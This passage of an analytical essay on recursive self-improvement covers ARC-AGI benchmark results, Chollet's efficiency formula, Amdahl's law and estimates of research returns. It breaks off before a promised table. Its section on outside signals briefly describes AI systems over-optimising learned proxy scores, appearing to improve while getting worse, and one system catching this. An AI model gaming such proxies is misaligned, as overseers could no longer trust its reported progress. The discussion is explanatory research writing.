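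They warn that without such feedback, an agent will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They imagine training an AI to reason like the people of its time. Five thousand years ago, it might have explained physical events with spirits, and 300 years ago with Newton's mechanics. People had to make predictions and run experiments to get past each of these views.

Silver and Sutton thus share the premise that worries the sceptics, but they think today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for learning this way. Agents can learn from many signals in the world, including costs, error rates, energy use and sales. They don't each have to try everything in reality, because they can plan with a predictive model, as the robots in LeCun's lecture do, and correct the model when its predictions fail.

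The speed of this learning would vary greatly by subject, even in their own examples. A simulator can quickly estimate the strength of a new material, but their health agent follows a person's sleep and activity for months. An agent trying to reduce global warming might wait decades to see the full effect of a policy. Their essay makes a good case that needing outside information doesn't cap AI at the human level, but an intelligence explosion would also require that information to arrive quickly.

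### The signals available to AI research

Some parts of AI research give feedback almost as good as Go does, but in others, feedback comes only after expensive experiments or people's reactions.

| Question | Outside signal | Typical wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this code run faster? | A clock and a set of tests | Seconds to hours | The tests can miss errors |
| Does this method help a model predict text? | Its loss, or prediction error, on text it hasn't seen | Hours to days for a small model | The gain may disappear in a larger model |
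| Does the method work at full scale? | A full-scale training run | Weeks to months | Each attempt is very expensive |
| Is the finished model useful? | What happens to the people who use it | Weeks to years | Usefulness is hard to measure |

Code speed, which Anthropic also uses to test its models, is the clearest case of an easily measured signal that feeds back into AI development. Chen and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs, found faster routines for multiplying matrices and better ways to schedule work in data centres. Google's own AI systems run on this infrastructure, so AI was helping to improve the conditions for building more AI.

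Loss is nearly as convenient, and the text the model has to predict comes from outside it. A system could use loss to test thousands of ideas on small models, but it would need far more computing power to find out which ones still work at full scale. A model can also get better at predicting text without becoming more helpful or more honest.

Developers often rely on substitutes to measure usefulness. AI judges are popular because they agree with people about 80 per cent of the time, but they tend to give higher scores to longer answers and their own writing. If a model is trained hard enough to score well on any learned substitute, its true quality rises at first and then falls. An AI that used such a judge to improve itself could therefore appear to improve steadily while it got worse.

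One system has caught a problem of this kind by itself. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which spent several weeks running the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model without human help. Partway through, its changes were raising an internal score to record highs without improving results on an outside target. The system detected this and began to treat gains on the internal score as evidence against a change. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. However, it could detect the problem only because it could compare the internal score with the outside target, which people had chosen.

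Zenil and colleagues argue that open-ended self-improvement would eventually have to improve its own evaluators. Several projects from 2026 already train the evaluator alongside the model. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this solves the problem or only moves it, since the new evaluator also needs something to check it against.

The wait for outside signals could set the minimum time per round that Ord describes. If every round included a three-month training run, there could be at most four rounds a year, however fast the AI thought. The AI could shorten the wait by learning to predict the results of large runs from small ones, as human researchers already try to do. Each large run would then test those predictions, so the AI could also get better at deciding which runs it needs.

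## Skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet distinguishes skill, what a system can do, from intelligence, how efficiently it gains new skills. By this definition, an AI that could learn as much from one training run as it now learns from ten would be more intelligent, even if it ended up with the same abilities. The distinction gives sceptics of recursive self-improvement an argument that doesn't depend on bodies or culture. Today's AI may be highly skilled only because developers have given it so much practice, in which case it would struggle with research problems that nobody has practised.

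Chollet objects to most tests of AI because developers know the tasks in advance. They can get a high score by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data, and a score achieved in either way doesn't measure how well the system would handle a task its developers never thought of.

### The formula

Chollet imagines a learner that practises a task and then writes a program to perform it. The learner cannot change the program during the final test. The test results measure the program's skill, while intelligence is a property of the learner. In machine learning, the learner could be a training algorithm and the program could be the trained network.

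He measures knowledge by the length of programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task well enough. H(S) is its length in bits, and H(S | K) is how many bits it takes to specify S for someone who already has K. A learner's intelligence over a range of tasks is the average, across those tasks, of

ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E),

where the sum runs over every course of practice C that ends in success. The parts are as follows:

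- **P, priors:** the share of the solution that the learner has at the start, or [H(S) − H(S | start)] / H(S).
- **E, experience:** the relevant information in each lesson that the learner doesn't yet have, added up over all lessons and divided by H(S).
- **GD, generalisation difficulty:** H(S | B, start) / H(S), where B is the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. This is the share of the solution still missing from B and the learner's starting knowledge.
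- **θ and ω:** the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and the value people place on solving it.
- **p(C):** the probability of that course of practice. A learner that succeeds only half the time loses about half the credit.

Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest summary of past practice leaves out something that the test requires. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits them is "true if the number is above zero", but this rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the "true" point and 0.65 from the "false" one.

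Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. Two learners each start with 20 of those bits, and ten facts worth 8 bits each make up the rest. Each lesson teaches one fact. The fast learner needs one lesson per fact and the slow learner needs five, but both end up equally skilled. A fact the slow learner hasn't absorbed still counts as new in the next lesson, so the slow learner's experience is 50 × 8 / 100 = 4. GD is 0.3 for both learners, and the other terms equal 1. For comparison, a third system has the whole solution built in by its developers.

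| Learner | Lessons | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Slow | 50 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Solution built in | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner needs five times as many lessons, but its score is only 4.2 times lower because the score also depends on starting knowledge. The third system performs the task perfectly but scores zero because it had nothing to work out.

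The formula leaves out time, computing power and energy, though Chollet mentions them as possible additions. If the slow learner took a lesson every second and the fast one took one a day, the slow learner would finish in under a minute and the fast one in ten days. Leaving out time matters a great deal for the intelligence explosion hypothesis, which is a claim about speed.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for research, not as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about such definitions, raises doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it treats efficient learning as clearly one manifestation of intelligence.

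### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a first practical attempt at measuring skill-acquisition efficiency. Each task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. In one public task, the rule is to fill every area enclosed by green lines with yellow. Every task has a different rule. The tasks need no language or general knowledge, only the basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes that children pick up by about the age of four. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent.

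Language models scored under 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 even as developers made them vastly larger, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of a 2026 interview. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length, then scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet considered this real progress, but in a post that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, he calls the test the most basic assessment of its kind and says that failing it shows a near-total inability to adapt.

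ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025 with the same format and more complicated rules. In one task, a key at the top of the grid pairs shapes with colours, and the solver has to notice that a shape's colour depends on how many holes it has. At least two members of the public solved each task.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come with no instructions. In one public game, the player steers a block through a maze and has to discover that touching certain symbols changes a key, which must match the lock at the exit. Chollet (2026) reports that when the test was released in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent.

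Models then improved very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for two versions of the surrounding software. The standard version lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other, a "provider adapter", also preserves its reasoning between moves. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, covers the results announced on December 4, which are the latest for both tests:

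| Date | Test | System | Score | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% | $0.20 a task | Chollet and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 a task | Chollet and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with software that refines its answers | 54% | $31 a task | Chollet and colleagues |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% | Not stated | Faisal |
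| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best frontier models | Under 1% | Not stated | Chollet |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard | 62.7% | $26,000 in total | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, with adapter | 99.9% | $19,000 in total | ARC Prize |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard | 81.2% | Not stated | Faisal |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | 70.3% | Not stated | Faisal |
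| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, with adapter | 100% | Not stated | Faisal |

Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize for an entry called Fields Model, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Three other teams also passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

These contest scores were achieved with limited computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours, with no internet access. That is about twelve minutes on one chip for each of the test's 240 hidden tasks. A similar system scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and learned each game without any change to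 the model's weights.

### Whether the models have become better learners

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player takes, which ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes as the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the series. ARC Prize at first compared players with the second-best human it had tested, but in at least one level a single unlucky early choice could make that person's score impossible to match. Within six months of the test's release, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, so it was learning these games from less experience than a typical person.

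Some of the earlier failures were due to forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Its original score therefore depended on the test settings as well as the model's intelligence.

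Extra thinking can also replace experience. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent on the standard version for about $48,000. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000. The cost fell because it needed fewer moves and therefore fewer calls to the model. ARC Prize found that the model turned the games' mechanics into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Better-informed planning reduced the number of moves it had to try.

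However, counting actions measures a model's experience during the game but not what it knew beforehand. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI reasoning still depends on knowledge from training, which creates new ways for a test to become contaminated even when its tasks stay secret. According to Summify's summary, Chollet thinks models beat ARC-AGI-2 through intensive training with automatic checks, without necessarily becoming better at adapting. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ substantially from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a perfect score that one team reported on the public games in July, at a cost of $2,986. Given that difference, it is weaker evidence than a score on the private games.

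Whether the models count as good learners under Chollet's formula depends on what is treated as the learner. If it is the algorithm that trains a model from scratch, all the relevant text it needs counts as experience, and its score is probably low. If it is the finished model facing a new game, its training counts only as priors. The formula's value for priors covers only knowledge relevant to the game and can't exceed 1, even if the model was trained on trillions of words. The same AI can therefore be a slow learner during training and a fast one afterwards. Both kinds of learning affect self-improvement, since an agent doing research has to adapt quickly to new problems, and somebody still has to train its successor.

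### From inefficient learning to no explosion

Chollet's recent work supplies most of an argument against an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't present it as one. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) argues that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". Chollet and colleagues add that AI can reliably automate a field only when its training data cover the field well and the work comes with feedback that a machine can check. People have to gather the knowledge and build the checks, which is slow and expensive. At the frontier of AI research, the relevant knowledge is thin because nobody has made the next discovery yet. An AI that learns poorly would therefore need human help in every round of self-improvement. Speeding up the loop would take more people, so it would not be an intelligence explosion.

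This argument is reasonable for an AI that never changes how it learns, but inefficiency is a property of particular systems, and a self-improving AI might work on reducing its own. Chollet (2019) grants that we have no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit, and suggests treating the creation of an intelligent system as an optimisation problem, with some computable approximation of his formula as the goal. An AI could do some of the optimising. If it succeeded, its successor would learn more from every experiment, including experiments on learning. Der Spiegel (2026) describes the promise of recursive self-improvement as an AI that "would learn to learn better".

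An inefficient learner might still discover an efficient one. Chollet describes natural evolution as an extremely slow channel for moving information from the environment into genes, yet it produced human brains. Research on learning efficiency also seems to meet Chollet's conditions for automation fairly well, because there is a large literature to train on and the results are easy to score. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand puzzles. At 67 cents a run, $10,000 would pay for roughly 15,000 attempts, so an agent with poor judgment could try many bad ideas and keep the few that worked.

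Researchers have already found large improvements in skill-acquisition efficiency. In 2025 the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, scored 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 without pretraining on general text. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent in 2026. The newer model is about ten times larger and may have had more practice puzzles, so not all of the gain comes from more efficient learning. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, yet it solves 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes on each.

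Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for short rules that explain a puzzle, and solves 13.33 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public tasks for $0.000035 each. Claude models helped with the code and research, so AI is already assisting some work on more efficient learning. These projects make it hard to believe that today's inefficiency is permanent. They don't show that an AI could make such discoveries alone, or that one discovery would make the next easier.

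Efficiency in Chollet's sense also has a ceiling. The fast learner in the worked example takes in each relevant fact only once, so it has no waste to remove. The slow learner could improve its score by a factor of 4.2 at most. A system that kept improving its use of information would therefore eventually level off, at least by this measure. Nobody knows how far above human efficiency the ceiling is. An AI that reached it could still gain by running faster or in more copies, neither of which is included in the formula.

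A learning method that works on small puzzles may fail at full scale. The harder objection for believers in an intelligence explosion to answer is that better learning methods may need a kind of inventiveness that the ARC tests don't measure. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. In their January paper, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. AI's mathematical discoveries later that year make this sound too confident, but those problems were better defined than the search for a new approach to machine learning. Mathematicians had already stated them precisely, and proof checkers could confirm the answers.

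The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts the complaint about learning but rejects the conclusion. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He expects superintelligence by 2030. If AI can improve how AI learns, a large gap between today's systems and an ideal learner is a reason to expect more progress from self-improvement, because it leaves more room to improve.

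### What Chollet still believes

Chollet now runs Ndea, a company trying to build such a learner, which he discussed in Lightcone's interview *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (March 27, 2026). Today's networks learn by adjusting huge numbers of parameters a little at a time. Ndea wants to replace them with short symbolic programs that explain the data, which should need less training data and cope better with new situations. The usual training method can't find such programs, so the company is working on an alternative it calls "symbolic descent". Chollet puts the chance of success at around 10 to 15 per cent, according to Summify's summary.

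By the same account, he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. He thinks its core might fit in fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working with a large store of knowledge. Ndea also aims to remove people from the cycle of improvement, and he advises other researchers to seek systems that can improve without human bottlenecks. In the broad sense, this is a plan for recursive self-improvement. The account is a machine-written summary that may distort details, so its exact wording shouldn't be relied on heavily, but Lightcone's own list of topics confirms that he discussed AGI by 2030, the 10,000 lines and Ndea's "compounding research stack".

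Neither Lightcone's list nor Summify's summary covers whether an intelligence explosion would follow AGI. Chollet expects AGI, but that doesn't commit him to expecting an explosion. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a system could meet that standard and then improve slowly. Chollet's clearest statements on an explosion are older. In the AI Podcast Clips interview, he accepts that an AI might start "tweaking its own algorithm" but questions whether exponentially increasing intelligence would result.

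Chollet has kept his 2017 premise that intelligence is relative to a range of tasks. In the 2019 paper, he compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest, but even a very fit person can't survive on Venus. But he no longer treats the no-free-lunch theorem as proof, because he acknowledges that its assumption doesn't fit our universe.

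The premise about bodies plays a much smaller part in his later work. His octopus example depended on a newborn's built-in reflexes, such as grasping. Two years later, he wrote that such reflexes are too specific to matter for human-like AI, unless someone wants to build an artificial human body. The ARC tests deliberately exclude language and most of what people learn from their culture. He hasn't given up the wider view entirely. In an older interview, according to Summify's summary, he still described intelligence as emerging from a brain, a body and an environment together. His sketch of AGI also includes a large store of knowledge, which leaves an important role for what civilisation has learned.

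Chollet still seems to think that the surroundings change slowly. He and his colleagues expect today's technology to take another five to ten years to spread, even among businesses, and they say the pace of automation depends on how much society will spend on talent, computing power and data. Ndea's goals are harder to reconcile with his old claim that no AI could design an intelligence greater than its own, because a system that improves without human bottlenecks sounds much like the seed AI he argued against.

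Chollet could reconcile the two by saying that such a system would approach the ceiling on learning efficiency and then depend on science, as people do. In the older interview, he describes science as a self-improving system that produces important results at a steady rate while consuming exponentially more resources. If he still rejects an intelligence explosion, his argument must now rest mainly on that claim about diminishing returns.

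## Bottlenecks and diminishing returns in self-improving systems

Chollet also expects a self-improving AI to progress like the self-improving systems that already exist, most notably science. He says their progress follows a straight line or an S-shaped curve. When one part of such a system improves, the other parts become bottlenecks and offset most of the gain.

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky objects that world economic output has not grown linearly. If output doubles roughly every 15 years, the rate Hanson gives for 2008, it grows about a hundredfold in a century. Linear growth that doubled output in the first 15 years would increase it less than eightfold over the century.

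### Discoveries and output

Chollet and Yudkowsky are measuring different things. Suppose scientists make one important discovery a year, and each discovery raises output by 5 per cent. After a century, they have made 100 discoveries, and output is about 130 times what it was. Chollet could correctly call this progress linear if he counted discoveries, and Yudkowsky could correctly call it exponential if he measured output.

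A straight line on a chart of AI progress doesn't by itself show whether self-improvement is weak, because the line's shape depends on the units used to measure progress. The research group Epoch AI, for example, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points to a model's score. A steady rise of 15 points a year could therefore mean that the underlying technology is becoming ten times more efficient every year.

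Science and the world economy are imperfect tests of whether an intelligence explosion could happen, because both have had growing numbers of people and machines to work with, and an explosion has to speed up without that growth. Chollet offers better evidence when he says that science keeps up its steady pace only by consuming exponentially more resources. Economists have measured something close to this.

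### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with progress in fields such as computer chips, farming and medicine. The number of components on a chip kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law predicts. But by the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Almost everywhere they looked, effort rose steeply while progress per researcher fell.

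The 18-fold rise in research effort is good support for Chollet's account of human science. It doesn't settle what happens when the system being improved also does the research, because that depends on how much progress the extra effort produced. Effort doubled a little over four times in four decades, while chip density doubled about 20 times. So although ideas got much harder to find, each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of density.

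People did most of the research behind the doublings in chip density, and the number of researchers doubled only about once a decade, so the doublings didn't speed up. They would have come faster and faster if chips had done the research themselves and a chip with twice the density had done twice as much of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips run better design tools, so chips have always helped a little with their own improvement. AI might contribute far more to its own. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

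The figure for chips probably makes research labour look more productive than it was, though, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Adding researchers without adding equipment would have achieved less.

### Amdahl's law

Chollet's point about bottlenecks has an exact form in computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program gains when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

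1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster.

A research project might need 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of deciding what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 8 hours, and the whole project takes 28 hours instead of 100, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the 20 hours of judgment would remain, so the project could never become more than five times faster.

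Amdahl's law explains why a large speed-up in one task can have a modest effect on a laboratory's output. But the limit on the overall speed-up rises as AI automates more of the work. It is 20 times if AI does 95 per cent of the work, and 100 times at 99 per cent. So Amdahl's law can't rule out an intelligence explosion unless there is some fixed part of the work that AI can't do.

The law also assumes that nothing can make up for a shortage of the slow part. A team that is short of people to interpret experiments could run fewer of them and plan each one better. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with a number σ that measures how easily research tasks can replace one another. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power to do them with, research output can rise to at most

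(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers could produce alone. With σ at 0 and α at 80 per cent, this gives Amdahl's ceiling of five. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research, the ceiling is about 62. Even modest flexibility in how a team works can therefore weaken a bottleneck a great deal.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how an explosion could begin and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost almost in half, and further improvements to it can never cut the total by more than half. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates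 while the easy parts can still improve, then slows until AI can help with the rest.

Chollet's S-shaped curve describes a growth spurt followed by a stall. How reassuring that is depends on where the curve flattens, which could be far above human ability. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 economic model by Davidson, Halperin and others in which bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

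### The condition for an explosion

Harder problems slow each round of improvement, while better AI speeds it up. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If *A* is the software's efficiency and *R* is that total, then *A* is proportional to *R*^*r*, so reaching a given efficiency takes research proportional to *A*^(1/*r*).

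Doubling *A* therefore multiplies the total research required by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Now suppose AI does all the research and works at a speed proportional to *A*. Each doubling then makes the researchers twice as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The factor is below 1 whenever *r* is above 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the rest go as follows:

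| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years for ten doublings | Years for an endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 54 | Never finishes |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | Never finishes |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

At *r* = 1.2, ideas still get harder to find, and each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last. But the researchers have become twice as fast, so each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and all of them occur within about nine years. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much research, so it takes longer than the last even though the researchers are twice as fast.

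Software efficiency can't keep doubling forever. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those are. Ord objects that equations like this one make runaway growth look easier than it is, because they leave out the minimum time each round of improvement takes. At *r* = 1.2, the doubling time halves every six doublings. Starting from a year, it would fall to three months after twelve doublings, which would take nearly seven years. If every doubling required a three-month training run, the acceleration would stop there, with software about 4,000 times as efficient as at the start.

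### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on. They compared how fast software efficiency and the number of researchers had grown in three areas of AI research. Since no one has a full count of researchers, they counted the people who had published papers in each area. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9.

Those estimates would be high enough for an explosion, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three lies entirely above 1. Counting authors can also overstate or understate research effort. For example, the count misses some of the effort if the ideas that improve one area come from people who publish in another.

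Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to forecast progress after full automation. They start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, roughly the current rate for training. In their forecast, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, so progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months.

One number in this calculation looks generous, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers at work makes progress 2.6 times faster, although Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. In Tadepalli's model, doubling the researchers can at most double the speed of progress. With that limit and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. This doesn't change the conclusion, but it shows that people who agree on *r* can still disagree about how fast the explosion would be.

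The larger worry is that the historical data make it hard to separate software progress from growth in the computing power behind AI, which was very fast over the same years. Some software improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A researcher who attributes the full fourfold gain to the design credits software with some of what hardware contributed. If computing power stopped growing, software progress would slow more than the estimates of *r* suggest.

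Davidson agrees that this counts against an explosion, but guesses that the effect is small. AI companies probably compare old and new methods every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. This is reassuring about the companies' own measurements, which outsiders mostly can't see, but less so about estimates that outsiders made from many years of published results.

Other errors could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways of using tools, and count researchers as if only their number mattered. If no crowd of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, as Chan and colleagues suggest, smarter AI would add more to research than these models allow. Finally, researchers have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that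 range.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert agrees that AI will become central to building AI and still expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, lists three assumptions behind the usual picture of recursive self-improvement:

1. The loop is closed, so models can keep improving themselves and producing new models.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so the next models bring even bigger improvements than the current ones.
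3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

Lambert thinks friction undermines all three, but the second and third are stricter than an explosion requires. Improvements don't have to get bigger if they arrive at shorter intervals. A loop can also lose efficiency in every round, as the one with *r* = 1.2 does, and still accelerate. To prevent an explosion, Lambert's frictions would have to push *r* below 1, and he doesn't try to measure them.

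Lambert first argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are already good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on test data. But people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful, and the best researchers get many ideas to work together instead of improving one number. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a product, he says that over 90 per cent of the challenge lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. He expects AI to level off at research because there are too many things to try and too many possible goals.

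Patel replied in November 2026 to a similar objection that Cindy Wu had posted on X. Wu argues that someone has to define a good metric before AI can improve on it, and that turning vague goals into metrics an AI can't game is most of the work. Patel thinks AI research has plenty of usable metrics. Besides loss, he suggests measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He adds that good learning methods tend to help far beyond the problem they were designed for, as the transformer did after researchers invented it for translation.

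Patel also paid for a study of why models have become better at predicting text since 2019. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better artificial text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expert knowledge of other fields. This is evidence against Lambert, because agents can test and score this kind of work. But the study covers only the first stage of training, and Lambert's hardest cases come later. Patel's metrics could also mislead, as A-Evolve-Training's internal score did.

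Lambert also expects growing complexity to slow progress. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence. World output grew enormously after 1900, so progress evidently continued despite fewer patents per person. And Allen's brake is another name for diminishing returns, which *r* already includes.

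His third source of loss is repetition. The more agents and computing power a company puts into a problem, he argues, the more of their work will overlap. This could be serious because the number of agents might jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a day's work by one researcher corresponds to about 500,000. This comes to

10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

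or 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. The historical estimates of *r* include whatever overlap there was among thousands of human researchers. They can't show how much there would be among 20 million copies of a few models, and the experiments in which one team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten suggest that it could be a lot.

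Lambert finds further losses in the organisations that build models and in the intuitions their staff rely on. These losses are harder to put into an equation, but they fit Amdahl's law well, because faster agents won't shorten any meetings a company still needs to hold to decide which model to train.

### Whether today's loop is strong enough

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He is a technologist and science-fiction writer known for his forecasts about solar power, not a machine learning researcher. He says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

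Naam's chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the estimate is best judged alongside theirs. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort, which is *r*;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software gets more efficient.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without extra people or hardware. They note that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity, *r*, is about 1. For the third, each point on Epoch's index corresponds to software becoming roughly 17 per cent more efficient, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research about 15 per cent more productive.

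To estimate how much each point raises productivity, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high. By the same arithmetic, the loop would have needed about an 11-fold productivity gain over those 16 points.

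They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and Chan and colleagues agree. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, surveyed technical workers who put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Estimates of how fast software efficiency grows also vary, and one that covers every stage of training is tenfold a year. Putting these into the same formula, with research effort still tripling each year, gives the following strengths, where 1 is the threshold:

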